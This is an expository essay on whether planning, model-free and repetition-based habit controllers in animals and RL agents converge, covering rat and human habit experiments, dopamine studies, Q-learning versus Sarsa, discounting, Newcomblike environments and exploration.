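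With a drift of 0.1, a difference of 1 and no other noise, the planner's error is 0.010 and the model-free learner's is 0.055, more than five times as large. The planner's best step size is 1, so the latest reward should completely replace its old estimate, while the model-free learner's is about 0.18. If each reward also has noise of 0.5, the errors are 0.055 and 0.076, so the planner's advantage is much smaller. With no drift, both errors fall to zero. Planning therefore helps most when the world changes quickly and individual rewards are reliable.

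To check the result in a larger world, Simon and Daw simulated random tasks with 8 states and 2 actions, where each action could lead to up to three of the states. They trained every learner on the same 1,000 choices, then scored its policy against the true rewards at that moment. They repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of drift and noise. The planner beat the model-free learners throughout, by the widest margin where drift was high and noise was low.

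Simon and Daw then tested 55 volunteers, who watched a disc with four positions and chose left or right 500 times, earning up to five coins per choice. A choice usually turned the disc to the neighbouring position on that side, but on 30 per cent of trials it went somewhere else. Each person worked with one of 12 combinations of drift and noise. They left out five people who pressed the same button almost every time.

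Unexpected turns of the disc make it possible to tell the two ways of learning apart. Suppose someone chooses left, the disc turns to an unusual position, and the next choice there pays five coins. A model-free learner credits those coins to the left choice. A planner credits them to the position where they appeared, and rates the left choice by the latest reward at the position that left normally leads to. On average, the two methods drew on different rewards in 243 of the 500 trials.

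People's choices followed both kinds of evidence, the model-free kind more strongly. The model-free influence was weaker in conditions with more drift, and the planning influence was weaker in conditions with more noise. In each case the other influence was about the same. Both shifts fit the theory, but the evidence is strong for the effect of drift (p = 0.00005) and borderline for the effect of noise (p = 0.035). Simon and Daw also found that people relied less on planning after a large change in reward. They interpret a large change as a sign of noise, but it could equally be a sign of drift, in which case their theory predicts more reliance on planning.

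### The overtraining effect in later experiments

Later experiments confirm that rats can form habits through long training, but the amount of training needed varies greatly with the procedure. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) reports that rats free to press at any time form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. When presses were rewarded only during a 30-second tone, rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses. This was because the reward was less predictable in the second procedure, where half of the tones brought none. Rats that earned at least one reward in every tone formed a habit, even when the total number of rewards was the same in both groups. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to an action once its reward is certain, and that this inattention leads to habits. The result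 does not fit easily with Simon and Daw's analysis, in which unpredictable rewards should favour the model-free controller.

The number and rate of rewards matter too. Hu and colleagues found habits only in rats that had earned about 1,400 rewards at a high rate, roughly one every 15 seconds. Rats that earned as many rewards at a sixth of that rate stayed goal-directed, and so did rats that earned only 470 at the high rate. Each group had only 12 rats, and the direct comparison in the first experiment was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

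Having two actions available does not always prevent habits, either. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) describes habits in rats that had two levers at once, when signals indicated which one to press. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), by contrast, rats that pressed a lever for alcohol still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. They earned alcohol according to the number of presses, a kind of schedule that tends to keep behaviour goal-directed.

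The effect is harder to find in people. According to *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), several attempts to repeat the best-known human demonstration failed, and some behaviour may have looked habitual only because the experimenters had not made the reward unattractive enough. But Thrailkill, Elste and colleagues found goal-directed behaviour followed by habit in both rats and humans, using a sequence of two responses, each with its own signal (*Goal-Direction and Habit in Human and Nonhuman Behavioral Sequences (Behavior Chains)*).

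Even a clear overtraining effect does not show what causes the habit. A rat that keeps pressing for food it would refuse may be relying on a stored value, as Daw and colleagues assume, or it may press because it has done so many times before. The devaluation test gives the same result in both cases.

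## Habits learned from repetition

In *Habits without values* (2019), Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed that a habit grows each time an animal repeats an action in the same situation, whether or not the action is rewarded. If a rat presses a lever only because it has pressed it many times before, its habit is not an estimate of value, and the first premise of the convergence argument is false for that rat.

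### A strength that ignores reward

Such a controller keeps a number between 0 and 1, a strength, for every action in every state. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, build on the idea with this update:

$$A(s) \leftarrow A(s) + \alpha\,[\,a - A(s)\,]$$

*A(s)* is the list of strengths in state *s*, α is the step size, and *a* is a list with a 1 for the action the agent has just taken and a 0 for every other action. The strength of the chosen action moves towards 1 and the others fade towards 0, although in the simulations only the chosen action's strength changes. The Q-learning rule has the same form, but its target includes the reward. Here the target depends only on the action taken, so a press has the same effect whether or not it earns food.

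Suppose the agent with the lever and the chain has trained so long that, when the food spoils, the lever's strength is 1 and the chain's is 0. The step size is again 0.1. If the habit controller chooses, it keeps pressing the lever, because each press keeps the lever's strength at 1. If the planner chooses, it pulls the chain, and after seven pulls the chain's strength is 0.52 and the lever's is 0.48.

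| Controller after the food spoils | If it makes the choices | If the planner makes the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 17 wrong choices, then the chain | still prefers the lever, because its value never changes |
| Repetition habit | presses the lever for ever | prefers the chain after 7 pulls |

A stored value improves when the agent tries the bad action and experiences the result, but a repetition habit improves only when something else makes the agent take the good action. Occasional random choices would correct a Q-learner, but they do not help a repetition habit much. If the agent chose at random between lever and chain on one trial in ten and followed its habit on the rest, the lever's strength would stay near 0.95.

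The convergence theorem does not cover a controller that learns from repetition, because its habit strengths do not estimate reward. It has no values to compare with the planner's, so the two can conflict only by selecting different actions. They can also come to select the same actions, but only because the habit has copied the planner. If the planner was still making a mistake when the habit took over, the habit will keep repeating it, even in a stationary environment with unlimited experience.

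A repetition habit cannot learn a task without another controller to copy. Suppose it picks the lever with a probability equal to the lever's strength, *h*. With probability *h* the strength rises by α(1 − *h*), and with probability 1 − *h* it falls by α*h*, so the average change is zero. The strengths drift randomly until the habit chooses one action almost every time.

### An action prediction error in mice

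Many of the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, become more active when a reward is better than expected. Neuroscientists call this signal a reward prediction error, and it resembles the error in the Q-learning rule. A repetition habit would need a different signal, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. This action prediction error is large when the animal does something unusual for the situation and close to zero when it does the usual thing.

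Greenstreet and colleagues looked for such a signal in the tail of the striatum, the rearmost part of that region. A mouse put its nose into a central port and heard half a second of overlapping tones. Mostly low tones meant water at one side port, and mostly high tones meant water at the other. Eleven mice whose tail of the striatum was destroyed before training learned more slowly than 10 controls and reached a lower peak performance. Nine mice that lost only the dopamine supply to the tail had similar trouble.

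The researchers then measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor. In the ventral striatum, lower down and further forward, it followed the water. In the tail it rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and it changed as an action prediction error should:

- The response shrank as the mice learned (nine mice, p = 0.006), and changes in their speed and turning angle did not account for the decline.
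- It was smaller when the mouse had made the same choice for the same sound on the previous trial.
- It grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound, although the mouse had to make the same movement (six mice, p = 0.01). The ventral response shrank.
- It did not change significantly when a port unexpectedly gave three times the usual water or none, or when the mouse had learned to expect more there.

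Greenstreet and colleagues call the signal value-free because neither the reward nor the expected reward altered it. The habits it builds can still reflect value indirectly, since the mouse first repeated those choices because they were rewarded.

The researchers excluded eight mice because their recordings responded to reward, which weakens the evidence that the tail does not respond to it. Microscopy on six of them showed that the fibre lay outside the tail, but the researchers did not report checking the other two. Task events also explained a median of only 5.5 per cent of the variation in the tail's signal, compared with 31.3 per cent in the ventral striatum, although the recordings include long stretches in which the mouse was doing nothing relevant.

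Stimulation gives stronger evidence that the signal drives learning. The researchers used light to release dopamine in the tail on one side of the brain, on trials where the sound favoured the port on the opposite side. Over a session the mice came to favour that port (p = 0.018 in ten mice at low power, p < 0.001 in seven at high power). The light did not bias the choice on the stimulated trial itself, so the bias looks learned. Neither releasing dopamine in the tail when the mouse reached a side port nor releasing it in the ventral striatum at the moment of choice had this effect. When the mice chose freely without a guiding sound, ventral stimulation biased their choices and tail stimulation did not.

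To explain what the tail contributes, Greenstreet and colleagues simulated an agent that adds the outputs of a value-based controller and a repetition habit. The habit alone stayed at chance, the value-based controller alone learned the task, and the two together learned it faster. At first the habit added nothing, because the agent's choices were not yet consistent enough to copy. When the researchers also let the value-based controller's action preferences fade once reward was no longer surprising, control passed to the habit without an arbiter. Similarly, switching off the tail's output neurons in mice barely affected choices early in training, and the effect began to grow consistently once the mice were more than 65 per cent correct.

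Habits stored this way may last a long time. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work in which associations stored in the corresponding region of the primate brain lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement. They did not test whether their own mice would keep choosing a port after its water had lost its value.

### A habit system that copies the planner

Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, had already predicted that some dopamine neurons would respond to non-habitual actions. The model has a goal-directed system, which learns how much reward each action brings, and a habit system, which learns only what the animal usually does in each situation. Each system has a variance, as in the model of Daw and colleagues, but Bogacz's model blends the two systems' proposals, giving more weight to the more certain system.

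At the start of training the habit system is very uncertain, so the goal-directed system sets the action. The habit system then shifts its proposal towards the action the animal took. In one simulation an animal chose how vigorously to respond to a stimulus. The goal-directed system learned that an intensity of about 2 brought the most reward, and the habit also settled at about 2. The habit's variance fell at the same time, so it gained influence. Reward played no part in the habit's learning, so a goal-directed system that had settled on a poor intensity would have trained a poor habit.

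As an invented example, suppose an animal has just eaten its fill. Its habit proposes a response intensity of 2, with a variance of 0.1, and its goal-directed system proposes 0, with a variance of 0.9. Weighting each proposal by the inverse of its variance gives the goal-directed system a tenth of the influence, so the animal responds at 1.8. The habit then moves towards 1.8 rather than 0. With a step size of 0.1, it falls to 1.98, which closes 1 per cent of the gap between the two proposals. If the weights stayed fixed, halving the gap would take 69 trials.

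The weights change because the habit's variance moves towards the square of its latest error. Here the error is 0.2 and its square is 0.04, which is less than 0.1, so the habit becomes more certain even though its proposal is wrong. The goal-directed system then loses some of the little influence it had. If the habit had proposed 4, the animal would have responded at 3.6, the squared error would have been 0.16, and the habit would have started to lose certainty. With these variances, the habit gains certainty only when the two proposals differ by less than about 3.2. Random variation in the movements, which Bogacz includes, adds to the error and stops the variance from falling to zero. In Daw and colleagues' model, the size of the conflict made no difference.

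### Old habits in hurried people

A habit can also survive without affecting behaviour. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, taught 22 people which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols. Each person did the experiment twice with different symbols, once after 4,000 practice trials over four days and once after hardly any practice. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. Working at their own pace, people learned the new arrangement in about 40 trials after either amount of practice, so the practice seemed to have left no habit.

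The next test controlled how long people had to think. They heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared 0 to 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds, people could only guess. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, those who had practised for four days often pressed the old key. They made this error 25 percentage points more often than after minimal practice in the first 300 milliseconds after accurate responses became possible, and 7 points more often in the next 300 milliseconds. They also needed 155 milliseconds longer to prepare correct responses to the swapped symbols than to the unchanged ones.

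Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race between preparing two responses. The symbol quickly triggers preparation of the old response, and the correct one replaces it a little later. If the person has to move in between, they make the old response. After four days of practice, this model fitted 17 of the 22 people better than a model without a habit, but after minimal practice it fitted only one of them better.

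Another 14 people practised for 20 days, 20,000 trials in all. When hurried, they made the old error 10 points more often than the four-day group, although they were not significantly slower to prepare the correct new response. More practice had made the old response quicker to prepare, so there was a longer period in which they could make it by mistake. Speeding up the habit in the model fitted to the four-day group was enough to reproduce the increase. Someone looking only at the errors might therefore conclude that the habit was stronger, when only its timing had changed.

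An old habit may also slow people down even when they make no errors. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes an experiment by Martínez-López and colleagues in which overtrained people adjusted successfully to new rules but took longer to produce the correct response. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared swapped responses with devalued outcomes under time limits and found that the two tests gave different results. People have to withhold a response in the devaluation test but choose a different one in the swapping test.

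The hurried-response experiment does not show whether repetition or reward built the habit. During practice, people had to press the right key to move on, so the key they pressed most often was also the successful one. They then had only a few dozen trials with the new keys before the hurried test, too few for a slow learning process to catch up, whether it was driven by repetition or reward.

Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, partly separated repetition from reward. Sixty people had 600 milliseconds to press the key for a light in one of four positions. In half of the blocks, the positions followed a repeating sequence of 12. Occasionally two lights appeared together, one with an 80 per cent chance of a point and the other with 20 per cent, and the sequence could favour either. Models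 in which the habit's influence depended on the number of repetitions explained the choices better than models with a constant habit. People also relied less on the habit when it favoured the worse light and more on it when it favoured the better one, which suggests that an agent can limit a habit in situations where it has learned to expect the habit to favour the worse option.

The habit in these models is a running count of how often the person has pressed each key after the same two preceding presses. Old repetitions never lose weight in this count. If an action has been repeated 1,000 times, the habit favors it until another action has followed the same two presses more than 1,000 times, whereas the habit with a step size of 0.1 switched after seven repetitions of the other action.

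### Repeated errors and the case for stored values

In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) tested the repetition rule on a task that psychologists normally explain with reward learning. In six datasets, people learned which of three keys went with each picture, in blocks of two to six pictures, and saw after each press whether it was right. They could keep a few pictures in working memory, the short-term store for information in use. Six pictures exceeded its capacity, so any slower learning process should have become visible.

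Each picture had two wrong keys, and someone who learns from bad outcomes should avoid the one that has failed more often. People did this in small blocks. In four of the five datasets that included blocks of six, past failures had no detectable effect in those blocks on which wrong key people chose. In two datasets the pattern reversed late in learning, and people's errors tended to be ones they had made before.

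Collins compared models that combine working memory with a slow learner. Suppose the slow learner's entry for a wrong key is 1/3 and the step size is 0.1. After a failure, a reward learner lowers the entry to 0.30, while a habit raises it to 0.40, as it would after a success. The model with the habit fitted best in all six datasets and in a seventh where feedback was sometimes misleading, for a total of 594 people. Even a reward learner that ignored failures could not reproduce the errors. The best-fitting model let the habit take smaller steps after failures, so in people the outcome may still affect how much a habit changes, though not in which direction.

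Collins also simulated a choice between two options with different chances of reward. The habit alone performed at chance, but when combined with a memory of each option's latest outcome, it chose much as a reward learner would. Most experiments offer two options and reward the better one more often, so people repeat the choice that is rewarded more, and either a habit rule or a reward-learning rule can fit the data.

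Stored values can also explain apparent habits. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration* (2025) notes that people may repeat a choice because their value estimates are skewed or mistaken. An agent that learns more from successes than from failures would seem to act from habit. Collins's results do not rule out reward learning either. A model with all three processes also reproduced the pattern of errors, although its extra parameters did not improve the fit enough to justify them. People's choices also agree with standard accounts of reward learning when experimenters test them long after learning, without feedback.

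There is also direct evidence that people learn values they do not need. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026), participants gave credit to features of their actions that did not predict reward, despite explicit instructions and long experience, and this cost them money. Repetition alone cannot produce this, because the credit depended on the rewards that followed.

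The value account is strongest in the dorsolateral striatum, the region rats need to form lever-pressing habits. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) models dopamine there as the reward received minus the reward predicted from the stimulus alone. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that movement-related dopamine throughout the striatum may carry action prediction errors, but they too recorded dopamine responses to reward just in front of its tail.

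*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) argues that model-free learning is a poor model of habit because it depends entirely on reward, while a habit is supposed to be independent of its outcome. Reward learning and repetition may well both be at work. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (2026) compared 13 models of mouse choices, and the five that fitted best all included both a tendency to repeat earlier choices and some way of learning about reward.

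Evidence from rats comes closer to separating the accounts. Hu and colleagues' rats pressed less once the levers delivered the devalued food again, but the experiment could not settle why. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, cite studies in which rats kept pressing for food they would not eat after researchers damaged or switched off the brain network for goal-directed control. The planner therefore seems to do much of the correcting in healthy rats, and the system that remains without it behaves more like a repetition habit than like a table of values. A slow model-free learner could also keep pressing for a while, so to tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to keep delivering the devalued food until even a slow value learner would have stopped.

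## Two learners that settle on different answers to the same task

A repetition habit can stay in conflict with a planner because the habit doesn't estimate values. Two controllers can also settle on different answers even when both learn values from the same reward in a world that never changes.

### A walk beside a cliff

The best-known example comes from the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* in a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018). An agent walks across a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to a goal in the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Stepping into the cliff has a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start, and every other step has a reward of −1. There is no discounting, and the episode ends at the goal. The agent takes the action it rates highest, except on about one step in ten, when it moves up,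 down, left or right at random.

Two model-free learners try the task, Q-learning and a close relative called Sarsa. Sarsa's update is the Q-learning rule with a different target:

$$\text{Q-learning's target:}\quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa's target:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

In the Sarsa update, *a′* is the action the agent actually takes next, random or not. Q-learning uses the best next action even if the agent takes a different one. Q-learning therefore learns the value of acting perfectly from the next step on, while Sarsa learns the value of the agent's actual behavior, including its random actions.

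If the agent moves right along the edge and arrives at a square five steps from the goal, Q-learning's target is −1 − 5 = −6. Sarsa's average target, calculated from the same stored values, also includes the effect of random slips. The agent has a 2.5 per cent chance of stepping off the cliff next, which gives a reward of −100 and returns it to the start, 13 steps from the goal. It also has a 2.5 per cent chance each of wasting a step up and a step back to the left. These slips lower the square's value from −5 to −7.8, so Sarsa's average target is −8.8.

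Those differences lead the two learners to different routes. Q-learning learns to walk right along the edge, which takes 13 steps, the fewest possible. Sarsa climbs to the top row first and takes 17 steps. While they learn, Sarsa scores roughly −25 per episode and Q-learning roughly −50, because about one attempt in four along the edge ends in a fall. If the random actions stopped, Q-learning's route would score higher, at −13 against Sarsa's −17.

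More training does not close the gap. Van Seijen and colleagues, whose results Sutton and Barto reproduce, ran the task for 100,000 episodes with both Q-learning and a version of Sarsa that averages over all possible next actions. Q-learning's average score was the same at every step size they tried, a sign that it had converged long before the end, but it was still well below that of the Sarsa variant.

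Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that Sarsa also converges. If the agent takes a random action with a fixed probability ε, and the step sizes shrink as the Q-learning theorem requires, Sarsa's table approaches the only solution of this equation:

$$\bar Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Big[(1-\varepsilon)\max_{a'} \bar Q(s',a') + \varepsilon\,\operatorname*{avg}_{a'} \bar Q(s',a')\Big]$$

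This is the Bellman equation with one change. Where the original has the value of the best next action, this one mixes in a share ε of the average over all actions. The proof of uniqueness still works, because averaging two tables in this way cannot widen the largest gap between them. So each learner has exactly one place to settle, and the places differ whenever ε is above zero and a random action would cost something. (The proof assumes a discount factor below 1, but a factor very close to 1 leaves the cliff task almost unchanged.)

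Singh and colleagues also show that Sarsa's limit is the best policy for an agent that must keep taking random actions at that rate. On the cliff, with ε at 0.1, that policy follows a 15-step route one row below the 17-step route drawn in the textbook. The shorter route is better by only about one point per episode, a difference that noise in the stored values can easily hide.

The two learners agree if the random actions gradually disappear. One schedule that Singh and colleagues prove sufficient sets ε to *c/n* on the *n*th visit to a state, with *c* between 0 and 1. The rate falls to zero slowly enough that the agent still tries every action infinitely often, and Sarsa then converges to the same values as Q-learning. On the cliff, they agree only late in training, when ε is small. The edge route passes ten squares where a random downward move ends in a fall, and a fall lowers the return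 by about 107 more than the step it replaces. The detour's two extra steps lower the return by 2. The edge becomes the better route only when 10 × (ε/4) × 107 is less than 2, which means fewer than about one random action in 130.

Once an agent has nearly phased out random actions, it adapts slowly if the world changes. An agent that must keep exploring therefore has a lasting reason to keep Sarsa's values. In a three-state world that Singh and colleagues describe, two actions are worth 75.8 and 74.9 if the agent never explores, but 58.6 and 58.8 if half of its actions are exploratory. The second action becomes the better one, although the rewards and the world's rules are the same.

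### How much later rewards count

Controllers can share a reward and still differ in how steeply they discount it. Suppose a controller can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 in ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9^10, or about 0.70, so the controller takes the 1. With a factor of 0.99, it is worth about 1.81, so the controller waits. Each value is correct for its discount factor, so more experience will not make the two controllers agree.

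The switch comes at a factor of about 0.933, where 2γ^10 equals 1. Controllers with factors of 0.95 and 0.99 would value the later reward at 1.20 and 1.81. They disagree, but both wait. Whether different discounting leads to conflict thus depends on whether such a switching point lies between the two factors, and a task can have several. Compare an option that pays 4 now and 10 two steps later with one that pays 13 after one step:

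| Discount factor | 4 now, then 10 | 13 after one step | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4 now, then 10 |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 13 after one step |
| 0.9 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 4 now, then 10 |

Here the controllers with the lowest and highest discount factors choose the same policy, and the one in between chooses a different one. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) shows that, even with only two policies, the better one can switch back and forth any number of times as the discount factor rises.

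The best policy stops switching once the discount factor passes a certain point, which that paper calls the Blackwell discount factor, and stays the same from there up to 1. In the table's example that point is 0.8. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that it lies below 1 for every task that ends within a fixed number of steps, and that any finite collection of such tasks can share one threshold. Two controllers whose discount factors are both above the threshold have the same best policy. But the threshold can be very close to 1. If the choice is between a reward of 1 now and 1.01 in a hundred steps, it is about 0.9999.

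Brains may contain this kind of disagreement. According to *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, dopamine signals in rats discount future reward at different rates in different parts of the striatum, most steeply in the dorsolateral part, which rats need to form lever-pressing habits. If that region's signals train a separate controller, it will discount future reward more steeply than the others however long the rat practises. The recordings show that the signals differ, but not that separate controllers each choose an action. In Daw and colleagues' model, both controllers have the same goal, so this kind of conflict cannot arise.

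An agent that averages the values of two such controllers can reverse its choice when both options are delayed equally, which an agent with a single discount factor never does. Suppose the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.99, and the agent can have a reward of 1 now or 1.5 in ten steps. It values the later reward at 0.94, so it takes the 1. If both rewards are 20 steps further away, it values the smaller at 0.47 and the larger at 0.59, so it plans to wait for the larger one but will change its mind when the smaller one is close. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) studied dopamine neurons in mice and propose, in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, that a range of timescales explains why people and animals often fail to discount at one steady rate.

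### A world that reacts to the policy

Sarsa and Q-learning differ in what they assume about the agent's own future actions. Another difference arises when other people adjust to how the agent behaves. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car drives carefully on some days and assertively on others, and nobody else on the road can tell which, the careful days will probably go better. Once drivers learn that this type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it, and its journeys take much longer.

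Bell and colleagues call such worlds Newcomblike, after Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a predictor puts money in a box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. They point out that the car's situation has the same structure, so the rewards in their version of the puzzle can also be used for the car. If the car drives assertively with probability *p*, then on average an assertive trip earns 10*p* and a careful trip earns 5 + 10*p*.

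| Share of assertive trips | Assertive trip | Careful trip | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row the careful trip earns 5 more, yet the car earns most if it always drives assertively. A Q-learner that starts out assertive will occasionally try a careful trip, get 15 instead of 10, and switch. The other drivers notice the change, and its reward falls to 5. When it then tries an assertive trip, it gets 0, so it does not switch back.

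A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Always driving carefully is ratifiable, because under that policy careful driving earns 5 and assertive driving earns 0. Always driving assertively is not, because under that policy careful driving would earn 15 and assertive driving earns 10. Bell and colleagues proved that a value-based learner can only settle on a ratifiable policy, provided that its values become accurate and it ends up taking only its top-rated actions. Otherwise some other action would eventually have a higher stored value, and the learner would move away from the policy. Such a learner therefore can't settle on always driving assertively, even though that is the best policy for the car.

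Some learners never settle. In Death in Damascus, another philosophical puzzle, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo. Death predicts the traveller's policy and waits in the city the traveller is expected to choose. Avoiding Death earns 10 and meeting him earns 0. Picking each city half the time is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that takes its top-rated action, apart from a shrinking share of random ones, can't follow that policy. Death waits in whichever city the learner favours, so the learner keeps switching.

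Bell and colleagues show that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the world responds smoothly to the agent's policy, so the difficulty is reaching it. Softmax learners can mix their actions, and in an asymmetric version of the Damascus problem they reliably found the right two-to-one mixture, as long as their randomness decreased slowly. But Bell and colleagues constructed a task with three actions in which even softmax learners move away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they come near it.

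A planner can get stuck in the same way as the Q-learner. In performative reinforcement learning, the usual method is to find the best policy for the world as it stands, deploy it, let the world react, and plan again. If this process settles, it settles on a stable policy, one that is best in the world that results from deploying it. For the car, that is again careful driving. So a planner that takes other drivers' behaviour as given would settle on the same policy as the Q-learner, and both would be stuck at 5.

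A controller that rates whole policies by what they earn would choose assertive driving. It would conflict with the Q-learner whichever of them drove the car, because even with the policy-rater in charge, the Q-learner's occasional careful trips would earn 15 against 10 for assertive ones. Chen and Huang (2025) describe a policy-rating learner in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*. It deploys slightly different policies, estimates how total reward changes, and moves in the better direction. They prove that it reaches the best policy if the world reacts smoothly and mildly enough and the agent gets a large enough bonus for keeping its actions random. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that rates policies by their worst case over a set of possible worlds, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical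 RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem.

If the world reacts abruptly to changes in the agent's policy, there may be no single stable policy to settle on. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026), the agent draws a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. A simple learning rule then always reaches a weak kind of stability, in which no change to the policy would help on average if the agent kept visiting the same states as often as it does now. But a new policy can change how often the agent visits each state. When the stability condition includes this effect, every mixture in some worlds falls short of stability by at least a fixed amount.

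### Whether the learners were estimating the same thing

A defender of the convergence argument can reply that its first premise, that both controllers estimate the same quantities, excludes all of these pairs. Q-learning and Sarsa assume different later actions. Controllers with different discount factors weight future rewards differently. In the car's case, one controller rates a single trip with the drivers' expectations held fixed, and the other rates a driving habit and the reputation that comes with it.

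The reply is correct, and it saves the theorem. But it removes most of the argument's appeal, which was that one could conclude that an agent's controllers would stop conflicting just from seeing that they learn from a common reward. The shared reward settles only one term of the equation that each controller solves. The discount factor, the assumption about later actions, and whether to treat other people's expectations as fixed are separate choices, usually the designer's. Someone who wants to predict agreement has to check all of these. The theorem is still a real result, since it is not obvious that a planner and a table of stored values should arrive at the same numbers by such different methods.

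In the cliff task, at least, the disagreement is easy to remove. Singh and colleagues' proof treats the agent's random moves as part of the environment, and in that environment Sarsa's policy is the best one. By the same reasoning, if the ground were slippery and pushed the agent sideways one step in ten, Q-learning would also learn to keep away from the edge, because its value estimates would include the falls. Q-learning's original policy is right if the agent will stop making random moves, and Sarsa's is right if it won't, so anyone who knows which is the case can choose between them. In the car's case, too, the controllers' predictions can be compared with the reward the car actually receives under each policy.

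Differences in discounting are harder to resolve. An agent can learn from experience how large a reward is and how long it takes to arrive, but the controller with a discount factor of 0.9 can't learn from any observation that it should have used 0.99.

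## An option that is no longer tried

Experience can correct a wrong action value, though not a discount factor, but only if the agent takes that action. The convergence theorem therefore requires the agent to keep trying every action indefinitely, yet most agents stop trying actions that have given poor results.

### When the food becomes good again

Suppose the spoiled food becomes good again, and stays good, just after the model-free controller has switched from the lever to the chain. The agent sees this, so the planner rates the lever at 1 again. If the model-free controller chooses the actions and always takes the one it rates highest, it pulls the chain, receives the 0.5 it expected and learns nothing about the lever, which it still rates at 0.48. From then on the world is stationary and both controllers estimate the same quantity, but their conflict is permanent and the agent earns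 0.5 less than it could on every trial.

Random choices can end the conflict, but slowly. If the agent picks at random between lever and chain on one trial in ten, it presses the lever about once in 20 trials. The first few presses lower the lever's entry, because each one moves it towards the tray's entry, which is still low.

| Tries since the food recovered | Average number of trials | Tray's entry | Lever's entry |
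|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 160 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 11 | 220 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The lever overtakes the chain after 11 tries, which take roughly 220 trials. When the food went bad, the same agent would have needed only about 18 trials to find out, because it was pressing the lever on 95 per cent of them. The agent lost 8.5 in reward while learning that the food had gone bad, and it loses about 105 while learning that the lever is the better option again.

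The update rule changes an entry at the same rate after good and bad outcomes. If the food stays bad for so long that both entries fall almost to 0, the controller needs 17 tries to bring the lever's entry back above 0.5, as many as it needed to bring it from 1 to below 0.5. But those 17 tries now take about 340 trials.

Rarer exploration lengthens the delay proportionally, so an agent that chooses at random on one trial in 100 needs about 2,200 trials to make its 11 tries. If the chance of a random choice on trial *n* is 1/*n*, close to the schedule that Singh and colleagues proved sufficient, the agent never stops trying the option and the theorem's condition holds. But if the food recovers at trial 100, the agent will not have made 11 tries, on average, until about trial 360 billion.

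The delay disappears if the planner makes the choices. It presses the lever on every trial, and after 11 presses the model-free controller agrees with it. Eleven simulated presses, like those a Dyna agent makes, would have the same effect. However, the planner's choices correct the model-free controller's errors only about the actions taken, and can hide its errors about the others.

### Learners that settle on the wrong option

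A learner can also stop trying the better option in an environment that has never changed. Theorists study this in the multi-armed bandit, a task with one state and several options, called arms. Each arm gives reward at a fixed rate that the learner does not know.

A greedy learner, the simplest kind, always takes the arm with the highest average reward so far. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) repeats a classic example in which such a learner starts by trying each arm once. If the best arm gives 0 on that try and another gives 1, the learner never returns to the best arm. Suppose two arms give 1 on 80 per cent and 50 per cent of tries. The better arm gives 0 and the worse one gives 1 on their first tries with probability 0.2 × 0.5, so at least one learner in ten settles on the worse arm for ever.

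Adding a planner would not help this learner. With one state there is nothing to look ahead to, and a planner that estimates each arm's rate from the same tries also estimates the better arm's rate as 0, so the two controllers agree on a wrong value. A lack of exploration makes controllers disagree only if one of them has another source of information, as the planner did when the agent saw the fresh food.

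Even a learner that perfectly weighs the benefits of exploring can get stuck, as greedy learners can. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller choosing from a fixed set of prices without knowing how many customers will buy at each. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarise the question as whether a seller who follows the best possible policy is certain to learn the true demand eventually. Rothschild showed that in general this is not certain.

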